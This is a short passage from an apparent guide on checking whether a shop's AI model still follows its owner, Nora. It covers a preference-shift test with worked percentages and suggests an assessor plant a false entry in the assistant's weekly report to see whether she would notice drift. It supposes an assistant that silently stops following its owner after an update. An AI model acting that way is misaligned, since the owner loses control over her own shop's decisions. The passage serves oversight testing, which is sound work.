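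A preference-shift test can then measure how often new wishes affect the shop's decisions. Nora tells only the assistant that she no longer wants plastic packaging. If such wishes change the assistant's answers in 80% of the relevant cases, and the shop obeys 90% of the assistant's vetoes, they affect the shop's decisions in about 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. That would be a good result for someone who used to manage 10 points on prices and suppliers. But if Nora gave the assistant its instructions three years ago and has forgotten them, the 15 vetoes reflect what she wanted then.

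The assessor should also find out whether the owner would notice if the assistant stopped following her wishes, for example after an update. One way is to add a false entry to the assistant's weekly report saying that it approved a novelty tea, and see whether she objects.
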